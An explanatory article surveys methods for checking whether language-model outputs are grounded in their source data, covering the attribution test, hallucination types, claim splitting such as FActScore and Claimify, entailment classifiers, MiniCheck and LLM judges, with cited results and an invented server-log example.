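# Checking whether claims written by a language model are grounded in their source data

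## What does it mean for a claim to be grounded in its source?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. People often ask LLMs to write about other material. A summary describes a document, an answer with citations describes web pages, and a security report describes program code or server records. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also report what they have done. Such a text is grounded when the material it describes supports what it states. Researchers also use "faithfulness" and "attribution" for roughly the same property.

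Checking for groundedness means comparing each statement in the text with the source material to see whether the material supports it. This is slow work for people, because models write fluently even when their statements are unsupported, and a wrong detail rarely looks wrong. Programs now do some of the checking too.

The *source* is the data that a text should describe, such as a document, web page, table, log, body of code or record of actions. A *claim* is one statement in the text that a reader can judge separately against the source. A claim is *supported*, or *grounded*, if a reader could establish it from the source alone. Any other claim is *unsupported*, either because the source *contradicts* it or because its content is *absent*, meaning that nothing in the source settles whether it is true.

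### An invented example

In an invented example, a server log records 14 failed logins from one network address, one successful login at 02:31 from a different address, and the version of the server's remote-login software, OpenSSH 8.9. A model summarizes the log: "One address made 14 failed logins and then got in at 02:31. The server runs OpenSSH 8.9, which has a known critical flaw."

| Part of the summary | Content of the log | Verdict |
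|---|---|---|
| One address made 14 failed logins | 14 failed logins from one address | Supported |
| The same address got in at 02:31 | A successful login at 02:31 from a different address | Contradicted |
| The server runs OpenSSH 8.9 | OpenSSH 8.9 | Supported |
| OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw | Nothing about flaws | Absent |

Every figure in the summary matches the log, but the summary turns a run of failures and a separate login into a successful break-in. That claim may well be true, though nobody could learn it from this log.

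Even the verdict "contradicted" depends on assuming that the log lists every login. If the log could have missed some, the first address might also have got in at 02:31, and the claim would be absent rather than contradicted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of assumption explicit. Its worked example of a news summary includes the rule that the article is a complete and authoritative description of the events.

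### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns the idea of support into a procedure that annotators can follow, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the part of a source that a system offers as evidence, if a "generic hearer", an idealized ordinary listener, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. For the invented log, this listener would affirm "According to the log, one address made 14 failed logins" but not "According to the log, OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw".

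The test applies only to statements with a clear meaning, not to questions or commands, but many sentences depend on earlier text for their meaning. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and annotators should judge that fuller version. They also need a date to count back from to assess "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". They may use some reasoning, so a passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release month supports the statement about his age, even though it doesn't contain the number 25.

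Annotators work in two stages. They first see the model's output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and answer whether they can interpret all of the output. They see the source only if they answer yes, and then judge whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at the start, because a reader who can see it can fill gaps in a vague sentence without noticing.

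The source must support all of the information in the output. If the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, the answer "late 1904" fails. An output also fails if its wording or missing context makes it misleading. Under the instructions, annotators apply a standard from journalism, which is whether the writer of the source would accept the output as an accurate representation. They must ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which is evaluated separately.

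The group tested the procedure on conversational answers (from two data sets, QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and one-sentence descriptions of Wikipedia tables. Nine trained annotators rated the outputs, with five judgments for each. One result from QReCC serves as a check on the test itself. Among interpretable answers, about 87 to 88 percent were attributable when the models had been trained on examples from QReCC and could read the relevant document, compared with 22 to 25 percent for models with the same kind of training but no document. Pairs of annotators agreed on attribution in 88 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the data set, which is good agreement for a task of this kind.

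Only 54 percent of the interpretable reference summaries for the news articles passed, even though they came from highlights written by journalists. In one, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool was at the bottom of its division, which the article did not mention. The journalist probably assumed that sports readers knew this. A summary can therefore fail the test without being wrong or badly written.

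### Grounded and true

Groundedness and truth are separate properties, and all four combinations occur. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries that are hard for automatic checkers to judge, gives an example. If a passage reads "water has a smell", the statement "water is odorless" is true but ungrounded. The table adds two cases from the annotator instructions of Rashkin and colleagues.

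| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The source gives 1904 as the subway's opening year, and the claim repeats it | The passage reads "water has a smell", and the claim repeats it |
| **Not grounded** | The passage reads "water has a smell", and the claim is "water is odorless" | The source lists two basketball players with four awards each, and the claim credits four more players with the same number |

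Whether a system should repeat a source's claim that "water has a smell" depends on what Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy, a rule for which information prevails when two sources disagree. Their example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. If a model reads it and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, summarization research would count the answer as an error, but research on general question answering would not.

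Operators have good reasons to let the source prevail over the model's own knowledge. Often the task is to report what a document contains. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's mistakes left in, and an investigator who suspects that an intruder has altered a log needs to see the altered entries. A model that corrects its source without mentioning it hides this evidence, and some of its corrections will be wrong. The model's knowledge also goes out of date, and an up-to-date document should then override it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, even though the 2024 Paris games had already taken place.

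Checking whether a source supports a claim is also more practical than checking whether the claim is true, because it requires only the claim and the source. Judging truth requires some outside authority, which, as Bang and colleagues point out, can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. An operator can address the quality of the sources separately by choosing better ones. The drawback is that a perfectly grounded system passes on any errors in its source. For example, a medical advice line that relies on an outdated leaflet could give harmful advice even if every claim is grounded.

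### Contradictions and additions

"Hallucination" is the common name for false or unsupported content from a model. Liu and colleagues trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the input sentence. Work on summaries then divided hallucinations into two kinds. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the articles' own journalists. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary. A hallucination was *intrinsic* if it misused material from the article and *extrinsic* if it added something that a reader could not infer from the article. One system produced an intrinsic hallucination when it called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", since the article presented Khan as a likely rival in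 the coming election. Another produced an extrinsic hallucination when it dated the election to 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article.

Additions were far more common than misuse of the source (intrinsic errors). Between 63 and 72 percent of the systems' summaries contained an addition, while 17 to 20 percent contained an intrinsic error. Over 90 percent of the additions were also factually wrong, but the systems were small by current standards, so this figure should not be applied to newer models. Additions also appeared in 73 percent of the journalists' summaries, and the researchers presumed those additions were true.

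The later survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) draws this distinction more sharply. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it but may still be accurate. In the login example, the claim about a break-in would be intrinsic and the claim about a software flaw would be extrinsic.

The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" now have a second meaning. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and "intrinsic" for anything that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) presents this as useful in practice because each kind of hallucination can then be checked against a definite body of evidence. But the unsupported software flaw could now be called either intrinsic or extrinsic, depending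 on the definition. A reported rate of extrinsic hallucination therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used, so "contradicted" and "absent" are safer terms.

Definitions also differ on whether a claim counts as an error when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported span as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown, and a text contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model gives the population of Freedonia, a fictional country, as two million. The retrieved document doesn't give a population, so the claim is unknown and doesn't count as a hallucination, though it would fail the "according to" test.

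### Terms behind the checking methods

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to give a model a source. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and puts them in the model's prompt, and the model uses them as the source for its answer. A RAG system can fail because the search retrieved the wrong passage or because the model departed from the right one. Checking the answer against the retrieved passages can detect only the second kind of failure.

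Most automatic methods build on entailment. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Entailment is directional, so "the server runs OpenSSH 8.9" entails "the server runs OpenSSH", but the second does not entail the first. Programs usually choose among entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond to supported, contradicted and absent. Maynez and colleagues found that an entailment model's scores had a moderate rank correlation with human judgments of faithfulness, 0.43 where 1 would be perfect, while scores based on word overlap reached at most 0.20.

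A checker is any program that takes a claim and a source and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Some checkers are models trained specifically for this task. Others, called LLM judges, are general language models that receive the claim, the source and written instructions. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, for example, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 their definitions of support and had it label sentences from machine-written summaries. An LLM judge is easy to set up and adapt, since changing the standard only means changing the instructions.

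Three numbers describe how well a checker finds unsupported sentences. Precision is the share of the sentences it flags that really are unsupported. Recall is the share of all unsupported sentences that it flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In tests by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 had a precision of 69.8 percent and a recall of 71.0 percent, for an F1 of 70.4. DeepSeek-V3 was usually right when it flagged a sentence (90.1 percent precision) but missed most of the sentences it should have flagged (21.3 percent recall). Its F1 was 34.5, below the plain average of about 56, because the F1 formula gives more weight to the lower figure.

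### How much may the reader add?

Every reader relies on background knowledge as well as the source. For example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus "became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963", and a model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament. Readers who follow golf will find this fully supported because they know the green jacket goes to the winner of the Masters, but other readers will find no mention of the Masters in the article. Ding and colleagues use this case to argue against the idea of a "generic hearer" with no particular background, because real annotators do have particular backgrounds.

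They address this by giving such sentences their own class. Here *D* is the document plus knowledge of the language, and *E* is knowledge of the world outside the document. A sentence is supported if *D* logically implies it, and contradicting if *D* implies its opposite. It is "Out-Dependent" if *D* alone does not imply it but *D* and *E* together do, and fabricated if even both together do not. The Masters sentence is Out-Dependent, as were about 9 percent of the sentences in their collection. They label a sentence "Ambiguous" if it falls into different classes on different readings.

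Researchers disagree about which of these cases to accept. Maynez and colleagues would allow additions that improve a summary, provided they are factual given the document and relevant background knowledge. They argue that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, but the annotators were still more lenient than the two experts who rated a sample. Many of the disagreements were over names, such as whether a passage about "mayer" was clearly about John Mayer. Rashkin and colleagues let whoever uses the test decide how strict to be.

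Under the entailment challenge's rule, the text and background knowledge together must entail the hypothesis, but the knowledge alone must not. Knowledge may therefore help to interpret the source but may not replace it. The Masters sentence passes. In the login example, suppose that a public list of software flaws includes a critical one for OpenSSH 8.9. The claim "OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw" fails, because the list alone establishes it. The claim "this server runs software with a known critical flaw" passes, because it requires both the version from the log and the flaw from the list.

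Inference raises the same difficulty even when no outside facts are involved. Many readers would conclude from 14 failed logins that someone was trying to guess a password. That conclusion may be "most likely true", which is enough under the entailment definition. It does not follow logically, because a forgotten script with an expired password would leave the same entries, so it fails the stricter standard of Ding and colleagues. An operator who wants the summary to mention software flaws can supply the list of flaws as a second source. There is no such document to add for the conclusion about password guessing, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether "likely" is enough.

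## How is a generated text split into claims that can be checked?

Under the "according to" test, a whole output fails if any part of it lacks support. That result is of little use for a long text because it does not show which part lacks support. Even a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found this in 40 percent of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. Many methods therefore start with *claim splitting*, which breaks a text into separate claims and rewrites each one so that a reader can understand it alone. A checker then compares each claim with the source.

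People who judge a text as a whole also miss errors. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied four collections of summaries in which human annotators had given each summary a single label. Five LLM judges rated the same summaries sentence by sentence. In one collection, all five judges flagged at least one sentence in 40 percent of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. In the other three, the figure was between 2 and 14 percent. A human reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The annotators seem to have accepted summaries that were mostly right.

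### FActScore and the share of supported claims

The usual score for a split text is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. It comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed so that a text with one mistake would score higher than a text with ten. They split a response *y* into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compare each fact with a knowledge source *C*:

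f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the share of atomic facts in a response that a knowledge source supports, averaged over the prompts that the model answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A model proposed the atomic facts, human annotators corrected them, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent.

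The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether *C* supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the information in *C* does not conflict or overlap. The second assumption is the hardest to accept outside biographies. In the login example, the server's software version counts as much as the false report of a break-in. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less.

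Min and colleagues built their splitter for biographies, which consist mostly of checkable statements. Other texts contain advice, opinions and predictions. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how later tools handled such texts. SAFE added one step to clarify vague references and another to remove irrelevant claims, but critics found that the second step also removed many checkable claims. VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and takes neighboring sentences into account.

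### The steps in Claimify

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that extracts claims in stages from an answer to a user's question. A program splits the answer into sentences, and an LLM then processes each sentence together with the question and some of the surrounding text.

1. **Selection.** The LLM decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It drops a recommendation to use public transportation. From a sentence about a neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the figure and removes the opinion.
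2. **Disambiguation.** The LLM looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. If the context settles the meaning, it rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated".
3. **Decomposition.** The LLM turns the clarified sentence into claims that can stand alone. It puts inferred material in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can see what the tool added.

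Claimify resolves an ambiguous sentence only if a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning. One example sentence credits AI with advancing "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies worked in both fields, or that each worked in one. If the context describes Company A as a maker of solar panels and Company B as a firm that reduces farms' water use, readers would match each company to one field. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", the sentence remains ambiguous and Claimify discards all of it, including any parts that are clear.

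Between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences received this label, depending on the LLM. Discarding them avoids guesswork but leaves them unchecked and out of the score, so an operator should list them separately.

Claimify can also fail to detect missing context when a sentence has no ambiguous phrase. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which has no date. The login summary similarly gives the time 02:31 without a day.

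### How good are the extracted claims?

Metropolitansky and Larson measure three properties of extracted claims, including *entailment* and *coverage*. A claim is entailed if it follows from the original sentence and its context. Coverage is how well the claims capture the verifiable parts of the generated text and leave out the rest, not how much of the source the text reports. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", an extractor should return the two numbers and omit "iconic". An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" wrongly includes the first claim and misses both numbers.

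Their test of *stand-alone meaning* checks whether a claim lacks context that would affect its verification. Suppose that John Smith defends government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles, and an extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might reject this claim after finding that Smith opposes regulation of health care. The test therefore has an LLM write a version with as much context as possible, collects evidence for both versions, and compares the verdicts. Missing context counts as a fault if it changes the verdict. It also counts if both versions pass but the evidence for the short version does not support the full one. For example, a search for evidence on a claim about an "architect" of immigration policy might return a page about a building architect.

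Claimify was compared with earlier extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, using GPT-4o. Macro F1 in the table averages the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements, so both kinds count equally. DnD splits and rewrites text in a single step.

| Extractor | Claims entailed by the text (%) | Coverage, macro F1 (%) | Acceptable stand-alone meaning, Google search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
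| Claimify | 99.0 | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 62.5 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 57.3 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 56.2 | 78.4 |

Claimify's clear advantage is in coverage, and most of it comes from selection. Coverage fell to 54.4 percent without the selection stage, compared with 75.9 percent without disambiguation. Removing either stage made no significant difference to stand-alone meaning. GPT-4o also did most of the grading, although the researchers reviewed samples and mostly agreed with it. These results don't show whether a checker reaches more correct verdicts with Claimify's claims.

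When an extractor misses a claim, the claim gets no verdict, so the omission is easy to overlook. *Peerify* (2026), a collection of claims from peer reviews, used a small model to extract them because stronger models cost more to run. The small model had a precision of 0.889 and an F1 of 0.707, which implies that it missed roughly four claims in ten. Two stronger models had F1 scores of 0.895 and 0.915.

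### The score depends on the splitting rule

The login summary shows how much the unit of checking matters. Here it is as five claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One address made 14 failed logins | Supported |
| A login succeeded at 02:31 | Supported |
| The address with the failed logins made the 02:31 login | Contradicted |
| The server runs OpenSSH 8.9 | Supported |
| OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw | Absent |

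Three of the five claims are supported, so the summary scores 60 percent. If each sentence is checked as a whole, the same summary scores 0 of 2, because both sentences contain something unsupported. If the splitter also separates "there were 14 failed logins" from "the failed logins came from one address", the score rises to 4 of 6, or 67 percent, although the summary still contains the same two errors. The finer split only adds a supported claim to the count. A writer could raise the score in the same way by padding the text with claims that are easy to support.

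*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) scored the same biographies from 12 models using several combinations of splitting, rewriting and checking methods. The average score ranged from 33.0 to 61.5 percent, depending on the combination. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more.

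A score of 60 percent under one splitting rule therefore cannot be compared with 67 percent under another. Even under a single rule, the splitter may introduce some of the errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that FActScore attributes these errors to the model that wrote the text.

### Lost and added context

Splitting removes context, and rewriting puts it back, so the two steps work against each other. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a biography of Quentin Tarantino that falsely calls him one of the most influential directors "in 1930s cinema". The result depends on the order of the steps:

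- Splitting alone gives "He was a director", "He worked in 1930s cinema" and "He was highly influential in the field of directing". Two of the three pass, although "he" could be anyone.
- Rewriting these claims afterwards adds the 1930s to all of them, for example "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". None pass, because one error has spread to three claims.
- Rewriting the sentence before splitting it adds the claim "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", which also appears among the claims from another sentence. Three of four pass, partly because of this repetition.

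*Molecular Facts* (2024) identifies what is ambiguous in a claim and adds only enough detail to resolve it, since an incorrect extra detail can make the whole claim fail. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method relies on the model's own knowledge to identify people, which can introduce new errors. Wanner and colleagues instead give the checker both the short claim and its rewritten version, and tell it to judge only the short claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the pieces of a split claim to organize the evidence, then scores that evidence again against the full claim.

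Relationships between facts are harder to restore. The five login claims omit the word "then", which suggested in the original sentence that the failed attempts led to the successful one. A checker could approve every fact in such a sentence without testing the connection between them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

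### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

The evidence is mixed. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested several splitters and checkers on claims from Wikipedia and on longer ChatGPT answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores about 50 percent. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for checking, and AlignScore is the weaker.

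| Texts and checker | No splitting (%) | VeriScore's splitter (%) | FActScore's splitter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to harm strong checkers and short claims. They explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, where k₀ is the complexity of the original text and k₁ that of its pieces. Let e be the error from searching for evidence once, and E the combined error from splitting and from searching for every piece. Splitting helps when

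A(k₁) × (1 − E) > A(k₀) × (1 − e)

Simpler claims raise A, but more claims raise E. The researchers did not measure E directly, but they varied how many pieces they split each text into. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three pieces and then fell to 0.79 with nine.

They also identified four kinds of splitter error: omitted context, ambiguous wording, excessive fragmentation and altered meaning. FActScore's splitter tended to fragment claims too much, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. When an LLM reviewed and repaired the claims from FActScore's splitter, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, so poor splitting caused much of the harm in that case.

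These experiments ran a new search for each claim, which adds errors that don't occur with a fixed source document. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, tested splitting with fixed documents. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed results for specialized checkers, but it made checking two to four times as expensive.

Matching each piece of a claim with its own evidence may matter more than the splitting itself. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studies rumors from Twitter. Macro F1 rose from 56.4 to 62.7 percent when the model received the relevant passage and the correct verdict for each piece, but only to 58.7 percent when it received the correct verdicts with all the evidence repeated for every piece. Real systems don't have the correct verdicts in advance. When a model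 predicted them, the scores were 59.6 percent with matched passages and 43.4 percent with repeated evidence.

### When to check whole sentences

Whole sentences are better to check than smaller claims when the sentences are short, the checker is strong and the source is a fixed document, because splitting then adds work and errors for little gain. They are also better when the meaning depends on a connection, such as a cause or a comparison. *MedSNIP* (2026), a collection of medical claims, uses different splitting rules for different kinds of text. In consumer health advice, a sentence listing three side effects becomes three claims. In clinical case descriptions, each sentence is one claim by default, and chains of causes stay whole.

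Splitting is more useful for long sentences that mix several facts, and when someone needs to see which part to correct. It also seems well suited to finding contradictions. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. On common misconceptions, claim-by-claim judging was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate across four LLM judges, though the difference was significant for only two. On a set where incomplete answers counted as only partly supported, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate, because a list of an answer's claims does not show what the answer left out. The second result concerns completeness rather than groundedness, since an incomplete answer can be fully grounded.

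## How does a checker decide whether a passage supports a claim?

Entailment classifiers give a numerical score for whether the passage supports the claim. Some newer small models also give a score, but are trained on examples that resemble LLM mistakes. LLM judges follow written instructions and answer in words. All of these checkers can make mistakes when the evidence is spread across several places, and LLM judges may also rely on information about the subject from their training.

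### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model that takes a passage and a claim and returns a probability for each of three relations: entailment, neutral and contradiction. For the 14 failed logins and the claim "someone tried to guess a password", it might return 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03. Most checkers keep only the probability of entailment and compare it with a threshold. They label the claim "supported" if the probability is above the threshold and "unsupported" otherwise, whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

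Long sources are a problem because these classifiers' training data mostly pairs single sentences. *SummaC* (2021) reports that the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Its solution was to cut the document and the summary into blocks, score every pair of blocks, and combine the scores. A simple way to combine them is to give each claim its best score from any part of the source.

The table shows invented scores for three claims about a server report in three parts.

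| Claim | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Best score | Verdict at 0.5 | Verdict at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server runs OpenSSH 8.9 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.97 | Supported | Supported |
| Someone tried to guess a password | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.62 | Supported | Unsupported |
| OpenSSH 8.9 has a known critical flaw | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.31 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The verdict changes only for the claim about password guessing, so the threshold in effect determines whether a likely inference counts as support. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more supported ones.

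Many checkers use a score threshold of 0.5. How much the choice of threshold matters depends on the texts. According to *MiniCheck*, it matters little because most scores lie close to 0 or 1. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares the fixed threshold with thresholds tuned for the data. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labeled claims that MiniCheck's developers assembled, tuning raised the main MiniCheck model's balanced accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.5 percent. On FacTax-Benchmark, which contains summaries of news and dialogue, tuning raised it from 66.9 to 74.8 percent. Tuning requires labeled examples of the same kind of text, which operators with a new kind of source often lack.

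### Evidence in more than one place

Taking the best score assumes that a single part of the source contains all the evidence. Suppose that part 1 of the server report attributes the 02:31 login to an address owned by a provider called Fjordnett, and part 3 mentions that all of Fjordnett's addresses are in Norway. Anyone who reads the whole report can conclude that the login came from Norway. A classifier that sees one part at a time might score this claim at 0.20 and 0.10, so the best score would be only 0.20.

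Claim splitting solves this only when a claim contains more than one fact. "The server runs OpenSSH 8.9 and is in Oslo" contains two, and the checker could find evidence for each in a different part of the source. "The 02:31 login came from Norway" is a single fact, so splitting can't help if its evidence is spread across several parts.

The same rule can also approve claims it should reject. If part 1 gives 14 failed logins and part 3 corrects the number to 41, the claim "there were 14 failed logins" still receives a high score from part 1. Claims with words such as "only" or "never" have a similar problem, because confirming them requires reading the entire source.

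*MiniCheck* illustrates the difficulty with a television interview about airline delays. One speaker reports that airlines blame the weather and labor problems, which they consider outside their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A summary claims that airlines see both factors as beyond their control "but experts disagree". The reply disputes only the point about labor, so the summary is wrong about the weather. To catch the error, a checker has to connect both speakers' remarks and test every fact in the sentence.

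One remedy is to give the checker the whole source at once, which LLM judges can usually handle. Ye and colleagues did this and found that accuracy was not consistently lowest for the longest documents. But their documents averaged only about 400 to 560 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the result is weak evidence about how well a checker would handle a hundred-page report.

### MiniCheck and its successors

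MiniCheck is a set of small models that learned from artificial examples of these harder cases. Its developers needed artificial examples because ordinary entailment data sets were too simple and real LLM errors are expensive to label. One of their two methods starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, like the two statements about Fjordnett.
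3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The document and the claim become a "supported" example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. This becomes an "unsupported" example if GPT-4 confirms that the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts do not establish the missing fact.

The other method starts from a real document, so that the training texts resemble those the checker will be used on. GPT-4 summarizes each third of the document in one sentence. A program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 labels which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. GPT-4 also compares each summary sentence with the other two thirds, which may support it indirectly.

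Both methods pair the same claim with some documents that support it and others that do not. A model cannot label all of these pairs correctly from the claim alone, so it has to learn to use the document.

The main model, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It was trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 older entailment examples that earlier models had judged wrongly. AlignScore, the strongest earlier checker of this type, was trained on 4.7 million. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4, at nearly the same accuracy. These are 2024 prices, and LLMs have since become much cheaper.

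MiniCheck returns a score without an explanation, so a user can't see which part of a sentence failed. It also assumes that one document is enough to support each claim. The MiniCheck paper suggests putting several documents in one input when one is not enough, but its test data did not require a checker to combine widely separated evidence.

Later models address both limits. FactCG, from 2025, was trained on claims that require several steps of inference. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a model with one billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict. The model's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 78.1 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for a MiniCheck model seven times its size. Without the rationale, its accuracy fell to 57.5 percent. Telling the underlying model to reason step by step, without this training, made it less accurate, so a very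 small model apparently has to learn how to reason about support before reasoning helps it.

### LLM judges

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to ask it only whether the source supports the claim. The judge replies in ordinary text that ends with a fixed phrase such as "Final Answer: yes", and a program reads the verdict from that phrase. This method needs no threshold. The main choices are how detailed to make the instructions, whether to include worked examples, how much reasoning to request, and whether to use more than one judge.

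#### Step-by-step instructions

Ye and colleagues modeled their instructions on advice for students who answer true-or-false questions about a text. The judge first splits a claim into facts, then asks about each fact in this order:

1. Does the document mention the subject and the object of the fact?
2. Does it support the way the fact describes them?
3. Does it state the relation between them?
4. Can a reader infer whatever remains unverified?

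The judge rejects the fact as soon as the document proves a detail wrong. If the document merely omits a detail, the judge leaves it for the last question. For example, a document explains that ice can change into liquid water, and water into vapor, "and vice versa". It does not directly state the fact being checked, "Vapor can change into ice". At the last question, the judge can infer this by reversing both changes and combining them, so it accepts the fact. A judge that required an explicit statement would reject it.

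With Qwen3-30B, an open model, the full method had a balanced accuracy of 78.0 percent on FacTax-Benchmark and 76.3 percent on LLM-AggreFact. Asking a plain question without splitting the claim gave 74.8 and 74.7 percent. When the researchers removed the four questions but kept the splitting, the scores were 76.5 and 75.9 percent, so the questions account for only part of this gain. Rewording the questions made little difference.

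Qwen3 also comes in a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers. Under the same instructions, the ordinary version was more accurate and used 10 to 18 percent as many tokens, depending on the model's size and the benchmark. On FacTax-Benchmark, the 30B thinking version used 10,925 tokens and the ordinary version used 1,152. The ordinary version might use even fewer if asked a plain question, but Ye and colleagues give no token count for that.

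They also used the 30B model to train a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They first trained the small model to imitate the larger model's reasoning, then trained it on pairs of answers in which its own was wrong and the larger model's was right. Its balanced accuracy on FacTax-Benchmark rose from 56.6 to 72.6 percent. With this method, the judge was still sometimes too strict, finding the right passage but rejecting the fact over a minor difference in wording.

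#### Worked examples and reasoning

Worked examples are another way to explain the task to the judge. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to list every unsupported detail in a summary. The average F1 was 0.46 with instructions alone, 0.54 with worked examples, and 0.60 when the models reasoned step by step.

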